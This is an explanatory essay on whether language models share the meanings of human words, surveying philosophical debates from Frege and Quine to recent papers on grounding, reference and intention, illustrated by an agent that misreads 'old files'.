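# Whether AI Systems Share the Meanings of Human Language, and How to Test It

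## What it means to share a meaning

People give instructions to language models in ordinary words and act on the replies. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most models are then trained further to follow instructions and converse. Whether a model and its users mean the same thing by the same words is partly a philosophical question, because the answer depends on what meaning is. It is also partly empirical, because researchers can compare how people and models apply words, connect them with other words and act on them. The question matters in practice when a model works as an agent, running commands, changing files or sending messages without a person approving each step.

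Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old files in a folder, and the folder holds four.

| File | Last changed | Status | "Old" for the user | "Old" for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2021 | five years ago | replaced by later budgets | yes | yes |
| Second draft of a report | last week | replaced by the final report | yes | no |
| Lease on the office | eight years ago | still in force | no | yes |
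| Final report | yesterday | current | no | no |

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to delete old files. The user means files that newer ones have replaced, but the agent deletes every file that nobody has changed for a year. It deletes the budget and the lease, which are still current, and keeps an outdated draft. The agent then reports that the old files are gone, and the user believes it.

The exchange raises three questions. Does "old" in the agent's report mean anything, or does only the user give it a meaning? If it does mean something, is that what people mean by it? And do the two sides understand each other well enough to clear out a folder? Between adults who speak the same language, the answer to all three is usually yes, so the questions are easy to confuse. With a machine, the answers can differ.

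If the folder had held only the budget and the final report, the agent would have deleted the right file and satisfied the user. A short script that deletes files by date would have done equally well, and hardly anyone thinks that a script means something by "old". Success at the task therefore does not show that the words mean anything to the agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, defends a broader version of this point. It argues that people can understand a model's output within their own practices even though the model takes no part in them. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. The paper attributes this to the lack of a shared way of life, since the lion has the vocabulary. A critic may doubt that understanding needs so much common background, but the script is still an example of usable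 communication without shared meaning.

Shared meaning does not guarantee success either. A new office assistant might understand "old" exactly as the user does and still shred the lease, mistakenly believing that the landlord had issued a new one. One could also argue that the user and the agent share the dictionary meaning of "old" and differ only over what the user had in mind on this occasion. Linguists assign that kind of difference to pragmatics, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes as the study of the contexts in which language is used and what it conveys beyond the words themselves.

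A word can have a meaning without having the same meaning as its usual translation. Kennington's example is the French *si*, which English speakers usually translate as "yes". Asked "Are you not coming to the meeting?", a French speaker who answers *si* is coming, whereas an English "yes" leaves the matter unclear. A learner who equates the two words will get by until somebody asks a negative question. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models. It grants that a model's internal representations are systematically related but denies that these relations amount to human meaning, because human concepts also rest on sensory experience and social norms. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, and philosophers still dispute whether a model's outputs are meaningful at all.

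In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) borrows related distinctions from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière about grounding, the connection between a word or an internal state and whatever gives it its content. Referential grounding ties a representation to things in the world, relational grounding ties words to one another, and communicative grounding is the coordination of understanding between partners in a conversation. The user and the agent lacked sufficient communicative grounding, whether or not the other two kinds were in place. They needed what can be called shared interpretation, which means agreeing, as closely as the purpose requires, on how to apply a word, what to infer from it and how to act on it. Clearing out legal records requires closer agreement than clearing out holiday photographs.

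### Reference, sense and role

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) introduces it with the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States", which is true but becomes false if John McCain's name replaces Obama's. Only the name has changed, so the difference in truth must come from the men the names stand for. The entry treats a phrase such as "is old", which does not stand for a single object, as a function that takes an object and returns "true" or "false". The extension of the phrase is the set of objects for which the function returns "true". In the folder, the user's "old" has the extension {budget, draft} and the agent's has {budget, lease}.

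Two expressions can have the same extension and still differ in meaning. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who assumes that all animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney" then apply to the same creatures. Yet someone may be certain that every animal with a heart has a heart and have no opinion about kidneys, so swapping one phrase for the other turns a true report of their beliefs into a false one. Similarly, while the folder holds only the budget and the final report, "replaced by something newer" and "unchanged for a year" pick out the same file, and no test on that folder can distinguish the two phrases. Once the lease is added, a test can distinguish them, because only one of the phrases applies to it.

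Two phrases can refer to the same thing but differ in what the logician Gottlob Frege, in *On Sense and Reference* (1892), called "sense", which includes the way a phrase presents its object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but one presents it as a bright body in the morning sky and the other as a bright body in the evening sky, and people had to discover that they were the same body. Frege also gives an example from geometry. If three lines a, b and c meet at one point, "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" refer to that point in different ways, so the statement that they coincide contains real knowledge.

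A word also has a conceptual role, its place in a network of inferences and associations. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine, so the phrase has nothing to refer to, but anyone who knows it can infer that such a machine would run without fuel and that a person offering one for sale is mistaken or dishonest. Some philosophers hold that this role is the meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Ned Block, whose work shaped the approach, was unsure whether the role is the meaning or only helps determine it. The word "old" has a different role, as well as a different extension, for the user and the agent. The user infers from a file being old that a newer version exists somewhere, but the agent's date rule doesn't support that inference.

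Reference, extension, sense and role are all candidates for what a word means. Metasemantics is the theory of what gives a word that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist studying table manners, who can list which actions count as rude in a community or explain what about the community makes those rules, and not others, apply to it. Likewise, one can state that the user's "old" applies to replaced files, or ask whether it does so because of her intentions, her past habits, or the way English speakers in general use the word. The choice of metasemantic theory affects what counts as evidence. If a community's history of use determines what a word refers to, the source of a model's training text matters a great deal. If conceptual role determines it, the inferences the model draws matter more.

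### How a language model learns words

Training begins with prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should come out highest. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network, so as to raise the probability of the token that in fact came next. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

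L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the weights. This stage, pretraining, often runs over trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction.

Developers then train the base model further in a second stage, called posttraining. They show it prompts with suitable responses, and they use people's rankings of alternative responses to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, they also reward correct answers directly. By the end, training has exposed the model to the word "old" in an enormous range of contexts, and raters' preferences have shaped how it handles requests, but nothing in that training settles what this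 user means by "old" in this folder.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. Posttraining optimises the model for other things, and the goal that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner compare interpreting a trained model's successes to interpreting a test score, since a good score may come from the ability being tested or from a shortcut.

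Inside the model, words take the form of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and one can picture it as a point in a space with many dimensions. Kennington explains the idea with a simple table that records whether a word turns up near each of eight common words: *arts*, *boil*, *data*, *function*, *large*, *sugar*, *summarized* and *water*. "Apricot" and "pineapple" both turn up near *boil*, *large*, *sugar* and *water*, so both receive the list (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1). "Digital" and "information" turn up near the other four and receive (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

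cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For the two fruit words, the cosine is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, the highest possible value, and for "apricot" and "digital" it is 0. The calculation uses only information about which words appear together. This gives a computer some information about a word's conceptual role but leaves open how "apricot" connects with apricots.

Modern models learn their embeddings during training, rather than taking them from a hand-made table, and revise them in context. Older systems used the same list of numbers for "bank" everywhere, which blended its financial and river senses. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using information from the tokens around it. "Bank" therefore ends up with different numbers beside "withdraw" and "money" than beside "river". The same process can distinguish the sense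 of "old" in "old friend" from its sense in "old file".

Many current models learn from images as well as text, partly because people want help with photographs, diagrams and whatever is on their screens. Another reason is that people learn the meaning of "red" from experience with red things, which text alone does not supply. Kennington finds that his students cannot say what "red" means when he asks them, although any child with working eyesight can pick out red things. In a common design, described by van Duijn and colleagues, one network turns an image into an embedding and another maps that embedding into the space that the model uses for words. The model can then relate "red" to patterns of pixels as well as to the words "colour" and "blood".

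Tools add another kind of connection. Developers train models to call a search engine, run code or operate a file system, because many tasks need current information or an action that text alone cannot perform. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that when an agent deletes a file and then fails to open it, it receives feedback on its use of "file" and "delete". They add that this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, and changes its weights only if developers use records of such episodes in further training. The feedback is also limited in what it can correct. If an agent is asked to delete an old lease and deletes a current one, the file system will confirm the deletion, but only the user can tell the agent that the lease was not old.

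### Consciousness and intelligence

Whether a model shares meanings with people is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Van Duijn and colleagues adopt Thomas Nagel's formulation, in which a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A dog very probably has experiences, but it doesn't share its owner's concept of a lease. Conversely, a model could apply the word "pain" to the same cases as people do without feeling any. Someone who holds that words mean something only to a conscious subject will see the two questions as connected, at least when asking whether the model's own words have meaning. Even on that view, a user can still ask whether an agent will delete the right files.

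Sharing a meaning is also different from having general intelligence. Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, but these tests don't measure which things a model would apply an everyday word to. Two able engineers can ruin a machine part because one uses "tolerance" to mean the whole permitted range and the other uses it to mean the permitted deviation on either side. People can also share a meaning without being equally capable, as when a small child and a physicist agree about which crayons are red.

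### Kinds of evidence

A model's architecture, training goal and training text limit what it could have learned, so they provide some evidence before anyone tests it. The rest comes from the trained model. Researchers can ask people and models to judge whether a word applies to the same items, carry out the same instruction, or apply the same rule to a case. They can also use ratings or embeddings to compare similarity structures, meaning which items each side treats as close together and which as far apart. Conversations show whether two partners settle on common terms, and records of everyday use contain misunderstandings that no experimenter planned. Researchers can also read information from a model's internal activity, or alter that activity and observe whether the output changes. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) proposes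 that a model which approximates shared human meaning should help to explain the similar neural responses of people who are communicating.

Behaviour is the main evidence of meaning in humans too. Rhee notes that people work out what a speaker's word refers to from how the speaker uses it, draws distinctions and accepts corrections, not by inspecting the speaker's private thoughts. Quine argued that even complete behavioural evidence would not settle what a speaker's words mean. A smaller problem with ordinary tests, familiar from psychology, is that a single result can misrepresent the underlying ability. A child may fail because the wording confuses her, and a model may fail because it cannot produce the answer in the required format.

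## Whether a model's words mean anything

An agent's report that the old files are gone has the form of an English sentence, but something can have that form and mean nothing. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants leave a track in the sand that spells out a sentence. A passer-by can read it, but the ants have said nothing. A friend's text message with the same words means something even if nobody opens it. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output is more like the track or the message. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic meaning" for meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. If a model's words have no intrinsic meaning, the user supplies all the meaning in the conversation, and the model has none of its own to share.

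### Symbol grounding and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when many AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition contains only more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what the words refer to. The problem is to explain how symbols that a system handles only by their shape could refer to anything, unless people give them a meaning. The "vector grounding problem" is the same question about embeddings. Embeddings are less arbitrary than the characters in the dictionary because they reflect how people use words, but that alone does not connect them to the things the words refer to.

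In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Such a model receives only form, which is the marks and their order. They define meaning as a relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that a learner who sees only the forms cannot work out how those forms relate to speakers' intentions.

They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. In Bender and Koller's version, the octopus eventually fails because it cannot explain how to build a coconut catapult, having never perceived the objects the castaways talk about. Coelho Mollo and Millière point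 out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so they tell a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch and the replies still seem to mean nothing to the octopus. This version is harder to refute only because it relies on the reader's intuition about the octopus and no longer predicts any failure that a test could look for.

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 natural language processing researchers. About half (51 per cent) agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. For models that also learn from images and other data, 67 per cent agreed. "Understanding" is broader than reference, and the respondents were judging from much weaker models than today's.

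Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, disputes the inference that a model trained only on form learns nothing about meaning. Statistical analysis often recovers variables that nobody recorded in the data. In one well-known result, the step from "man" to "woman" in a space of embeddings has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although no label in the training text marked any word as masculine or feminine. Researchers have also trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of BERT, an early transformer, and found that the vectors carry information about grammatical roles and about which expressions refer to the same thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people wrote the text to describe the world, so patterns in the text reflect patterns in the world. For instance, people usually recount events in the order they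 happened. A model can therefore learn a good deal about meaning from text. Bender and Koller's argument concerns learning, so it does not settle the further question of whether the model's own words refer to anything.

### The argument from intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises: an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes, and language models do not have these attitudes. They conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless, however much a model has learned.

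Ambiguous words support the claim about intentions. A woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If that is right, her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to, even though the object was the other kind and her listeners thought she meant that kind.

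Their second example is "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the storage space at the back of a car, and Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She cannot use the sentence to talk about a car in Toronto, though, if she has no reason to think the Canadians around her will realise she means one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the example generalises to every word, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it with the conventions of one of them.

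Grindrod, following the philosopher Emma Borg, replies that people may have needed intentions to establish a convention without needing them every time they follow it. This reply doesn't settle what determines the meaning of a word that has two. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss a model that produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi". The surrounding sentences may show whether "kiwi" is the fruit or the bird, and so may the model's internal state. If it is the bird, the model should also give a higher probability to the names of other birds in that position. A defender of the intention argument can object that all of this is only evidence about meaning, and that the evidence available to Sita's listeners was misleading. The objection works against relying on context alone, but it is weaker against an internal state that leads the model to produce the word,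 because that state plays much the same role as Sita's thought about a mammal.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, a speaker has an implicit intention when a thought with a certain content explains what she says, even if she did not consciously plan it. They argue that models lack even implicit intentions, starting with how models process text. Tokens often fail to match units of meaning, the letters of "bat" receive the same vector whether they refer to the animal or the club, and the same architecture can process protein sequences or brain scans as readily as English. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about tokens.

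The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that a model first looks up. Attention then changes the vector according to the context, as with "bank". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its senses. This answers the complaint that models cannot distinguish a word's senses, but it does not show that one of the clusters is about flying mammals, which is the grounding problem again.

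A mechanical description of a model cannot establish by itself that the model has no intentions. As the blogger anotherpanacea observes in *Denotation Without Answerability*, an account of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. Some philosophers hold a view called interpretationism, and would credit a model with intentions if supposing them explains its behaviour well.

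If the argument succeeds, its defenders still have to explain why chatbots are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false, and learns something true. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, see a problem with leaving so much to readers. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano refers to nobody, the biography's errors are false only under a reader's interpretation, and readers who interpret it differently have no common standard for checking it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the sentences are false on their most natural reading, which is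 probably enough for most fact-checking.

### Inheriting reference from a community

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on the speaker's community, not only on what is in the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen use it to answer the complaint that models receive only form. In their example, a student named Luke has read a single sentence about Peano, which credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so that belief can't explain why his word refers to Peano. On the externalist account, a chain of use connects the word to Peano. Luke took the name from a text whose author took it from someone else, and so on back to people who knew Peano.

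A model trained on the same sentence might be at the end of the same chain. Its input would then be what Mandelkern and Linzen call "forms with particular histories of referential use". They conclude that being ignorant about Peano, or never having met him, does not prevent a model from referring to him, because Luke has the same handicaps and still refers to him. They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

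Externalism also suggests a reply to an argument by Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They imagine a language, English*, that has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If the text had the same statistics, training on English* would plausibly produce the same weights and outputs as training on English, so the weights alone cannot determine what the words refer to. Externalists accept a similar conclusion about people, that what is in a speaker's head does not alone determine what their words refer to. In Putnam's example, Twin Earth is a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets associated the same beliefs with "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If the difference between the planets can determine what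 "water" refers to, the difference between the communities that wrote the training text might determine what a model's words refer to.

The main rejoinder comes from Saul Kripke, who did much to develop the theory. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has received the name through a chain but does not use it to refer to the emperor. Kripke concluded that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the people they got it from. If borrowing a reference requires this intention, the argument from intention applies again. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, since children refer successfully without being able to describe any such intention, and they leave open whether a model could have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that it can be slight but deny that models have it. They add that a general intention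 to talk as the community does would not settle which bat is meant in a sentence about a bat in the window.

Koch proposes that a model needs no intention for its words to refer. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that the names and many of the general terms in a model's output refer to the same things as ours. Koch explains in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that Kripke's condition exists to rule out people who change the use of a name, as the owner of the aardvark does. People can choose whether to continue a practice, so their intentions matter. Developers build a model to continue the usage in its training text, and this design secures the continuity that an intention secures in people.

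In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as people. But a person who knows some Swahili grammar and no vocabulary can utter "Mbwa anabweka", and the words still mean that the dog is barking. Green thinks that a model sensitive to grammar likewise produces real words with their usual meanings. Koch replies that sensitivity to grammar is not enough. If a competent speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", she has not used the word, because she did not intend to. Koch also denies that models have intentions, so his own account works only if design can replace both the intention to speak a language and the intention to preserve a reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's names lie outside human chains of communication but that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

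Grindrod reaches a similar result from theories of language rather than theories of mind. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with its bearer and add information about it, and consumers, who rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of all their words, using language meaningfully but depending on people to maintain its connection with the world. This preserves part of what sceptics found plausible. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, a condition Grindrod has to drop.

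Baggio and Murphy object to Mandelkern and Linzen on different grounds. As internalists, they explain meaning through the speaker's mind, and they think the externalist examples are unrepresentative. A chain of use can lead back to Peano or to water, but it is unclear what object would start the chain for "democracy" or "mathematics". "Here" and "us" depend on the speaker's location and intentions on each occasion. Baggio and Murphy also argue that each person has an individual language, and that people understand one another when these languages overlap enough, not because they share a language whose words are tied to things. On their view, words themselves do not refer, but people use them to refer, with the help of mental structures that models lack. They still allow that a machine's summary of physics papers can be about electrons.

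The point about scope is persuasive even if one rejects the internalism. "Old" resembles "tall", which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old and short for a human being, so "tall" has no definite extension without a comparison. The history of English gives "old" its general meaning but doesn't settle which files in this folder are old. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention an exception, in which a model's word relies on the user's prompt. If the agent's "old" inherits the user's standard in this way, the agent's report that the old files are gone is false, because the draft is still there.

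### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded to Bender and Koller in 2022 by locating meaning in conceptual role, which they think a model can learn from text. The word "and" is the simplest case. Someone who grasps it will make these inferences:

from *A* and *B* taken separately, infer "*A* and *B*"

from "*A* and *B*", infer *A*

from "*A* and *B*", infer *B*

On this theory a model that reliably follows the pattern means by "and" what people mean.

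Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the 1s may stand for high voltages as easily as for true statements. The pattern amounts to the concept "and" only if *A* and *B* are filled with something true or false, and they have already argued that a model's sentences are neither. Someone who accepts conceptual role for the whole language need not grant that a model's sentences are neither true nor false. "And" has an unusually simple role, so very different systems can share it. "Lease" is connected to rent, tenants, expiry dates and the consequences of losing the document, and far fewer systems will reproduce all those connections.

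Twin Earth is the more serious difficulty. Speakers on the two planets make the same inferences with "water" but refer to different liquids, so inferences among words do not fully determine what a word refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept conceptual role for logical words but deny that it can account for most other words. A defender can combine the two theories by saying that history determines what "water" refers to and conceptual role explains how a speaker thinks about it.

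### What training selected

Coelho Mollo and Millière locate grounding inside the model, using theories that philosophers developed for brains. On these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, the system uses that information, and the state has the function of carrying it. Functions come from past selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they were selected for it, and certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges for a similar reason. A state with such a function can be wrong, as when one of these cells responds to an optical illusion and represents an edge that is not there.

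A model trained on text carries information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is just as indirect. It is harder to establish that the model's internal states have the function of tracking facts about the world, because predicting tokens is a task about language. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states acquire this function mainly in posttraining. If raters always rank the more accurate answer higher, some internal states persist through this training because they helped the model get the facts right. Their function is to track those facts, even when the model makes a mistake.

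The example assumes that raters know which answer is accurate. When they don't, the same procedure would favour states that track what raters believe or like to hear, and the theory would have to assign those states different content. Training on answers that a computer can check is less prone to this problem.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal stage of training determined whether a model means anything, when pretraining is responsible for most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate matters, since simple organisms have internal states that represent things and a highly capable system might have none.

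They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough in limited domains. Their evidence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Its internal activity encoded which squares were empty and which held the current player's or the opponent's pieces. When researchers altered that activity to flip a piece from one side to the other, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so the model was evidently using a representation of the board. But Othello, unlike ordinary text, has fixed rules and a small number of possible objects.

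Under this theory, whether a model's states represent anything depends on the model's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two would behave identically, but the untrained model's states would represent nothing. Behavioural tests could not tell them apart, so anyone applying the theory has to know how developers trained the model.

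### Images, feedback and action

Bender and Koller's argument concerns a learner that receives only text, so it does not directly apply to models that also learn from images or from the results of actions. Green's remark that models lack perception, and so cannot describe a beach ball in view as red, is also out of date, since many models now accept photographs. Baggio and Murphy ask where a model is located, so that "here" could refer to that place. If the model controls a robot in a particular room, one possible answer is the robot's location.

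The grounding problem is more persistent. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, but a digital image also reaches a model as numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word's embedding to an image's embedding connects two representations without explaining how either connects to the world. Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They see no clear reason why rewarding correct matches would give CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond those matches.

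Connecting a language model to a robot body does not guarantee grounding either. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the robot therefore adds nothing to what the model's states represent. Developers train models such as RT-2 further to turn images and instructions into successful movements. This training does add to what the models' states represent, because success depends on where the objects are. By the same reasoning, deleting files gives a software agent's states no new function unless developers use the outcomes in training.

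The argument from intention loses some of its support, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye partly rely on the claim that text contains no information about the things words refer to. Their main claim about intentions is unaffected, since something can have information without having intentions, as a security camera does. Goal-directed action is a better reason than information to attribute intentions, but whether it is sufficient depends on what an intention is.

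Inherited reference requires none of these additions. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. If so, isolation from the world does not prevent reference. Unlike a model, however, Izzy is a human being with intentions.

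### What each view implies about sharing a meaning

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a user and a model never share a meaning, and they cannot misunderstand each other, because misunderstanding a speaker means getting their intended meaning wrong. A user who read the chatbot's "bat" as sports equipment rather than the flying animal would have chosen an unhelpful reading of a string with no meaning of its own. One could still ask whether the meaning users give an agent's words is a good guide to what the agent will do.

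If a model's words inherit their reference, the model needs to know very little to mean the same things people do, at least by names and words for natural kinds. Putnam observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm". The model would be in the same position, so even a poor score at sorting trees would not show that its "elm" refers to something else. Shared reference of this kind gives a user little protection, because an agent could refer to leases by the word "lease" and not know that anyone needs to keep them. It also applies only to words already in use, since a name that the model invents has no history to inherit.

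If a word's meaning is its conceptual role, people can share that meaning to different degrees. No two people draw exactly the same inferences from "lease", so if sharing a meaning required identical roles, hardly anyone would share one. A tenant and a lawyer share enough for most conversations but perhaps not enough to draft a contract. A model's role for a word may partly overlap with a user's in the same way. Researchers can examine the overlap by comparing the inferences each makes, but they have to decide which inferences matter. For example, an agent clearing out a folder might know everything about leases except that people must keep the documents, which is the part of the role that matters most for that task.

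Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that two parties represent the same thing when learning or evolution has given their internal states the function of tracking it. A model could meet that condition for some words and not others. If developers rewarded an agent for finding files by date, its state for "old" might have the function of tracking dates, while the user's state tracks whether something newer has replaced the file. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the same expression can connect with the world differently for different speakers, so their account also requires communicative grounding.

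## Quine's argument that behaviour cannot fix meaning

Philosophers disagree about what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, but most agree that something does, at least for people. Quine denied that anything does. He argued that two incompatible translations of the same speaker could both fit everything the speaker would ever say or do, and that no further fact would make one of them right. If he was correct, no behavioural test can establish that a person and a language model refer to the same things, and no test could establish it for two people either.

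### Radical translation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who meets a people whose language no outsider has ever learned. She has no dictionary, interpreter or related language to help her, and can observe only what happens around a speaker and how he responds. Quine calls her task radical translation.

A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess at what it means. To test the guess, she has to put sentences to the speaker and see whether he accepts them, because she would learn too little by waiting for him to say more. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will probably volunteer only one of them, so the linguist would not learn that he would have agreed to the other two.

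To test a translation of "Gavagai", the linguist first needs the speaker's words for "yes" and "no". Suppose he often answers her questions with "evet" or "yok". She can repeat his own statements back to him, and if he usually replies "evet", that word is probably "yes". She can also respond to his remarks with each word in turn, and the one that leaves him calmer is probably "yes". Then she asks "Gavagai?" in front of a rabbit, a different rabbit, an owl and an empty field, and records his answers.

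Her records are evidence for what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of a sentence, which has two parts:

affirmative part = all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent

negative part = all the stimulations that would prompt him to dissent

A visual stimulation is a pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a short period. Quine refers to stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer. A stimulation prompts a speaker's assent only if he would have said no after some earlier stimulation and would then say yes after this one. A speaker who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will agree all day that someone is tracking a giraffe, so nothing in front of him prompts his answer.

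"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the speaker would accept "Gavagai" in exactly the circumstances in which the linguist would accept "Rabbit". Quine regards the claim that they match as an ordinary hypothesis, which may be right or wrong. His doubts begin when the linguist moves from the whole sentence "Gavagai" to the word "gavagai" and asks which objects it applies to.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

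Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the animal, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these, and the speaker would say yes and no on the same occasions whichever it meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage.

Asking the speaker does not settle what "gavagai" means. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to apply to the whole rabbit, since an ear is not a foot. But to ask the question, she had to decide which of his expressions means "is the same as", and a rival linguist could translate that expression differently.

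| | Linguist | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| the expression in the question | is the same as | belongs to the same rabbit as |
| the whole question | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same rabbit as that one? |
| true answer | yes | yes |

Gareth Evans, whose account of names Grindrod uses, objected in 1975 that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the grammar. Suppose a brown rabbit with one white foot goes by, and the speaker rejects "white gavagai". If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", he should have accepted it, because a white rabbit part is in plain view. Counting raises a similar difficulty, since the speaker says there is one gavagai and a rabbit has many parts. The rival translator can answer by translating "white" as "part of a white animal" and "one"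 as "parts of one animal", but then has to change both translations again when the speaker talks about white stones or one hut.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard hold that such adjustments will always be available, however unnatural they become. But Evans's objection still gives the linguist a good reason to prefer "rabbit", because that translation makes her account of the language much simpler. Quine agrees that linguists prefer simple translations and prefer to interpret short words as referring to whole animals, but he denies that this preference reveals a fact about the speaker.

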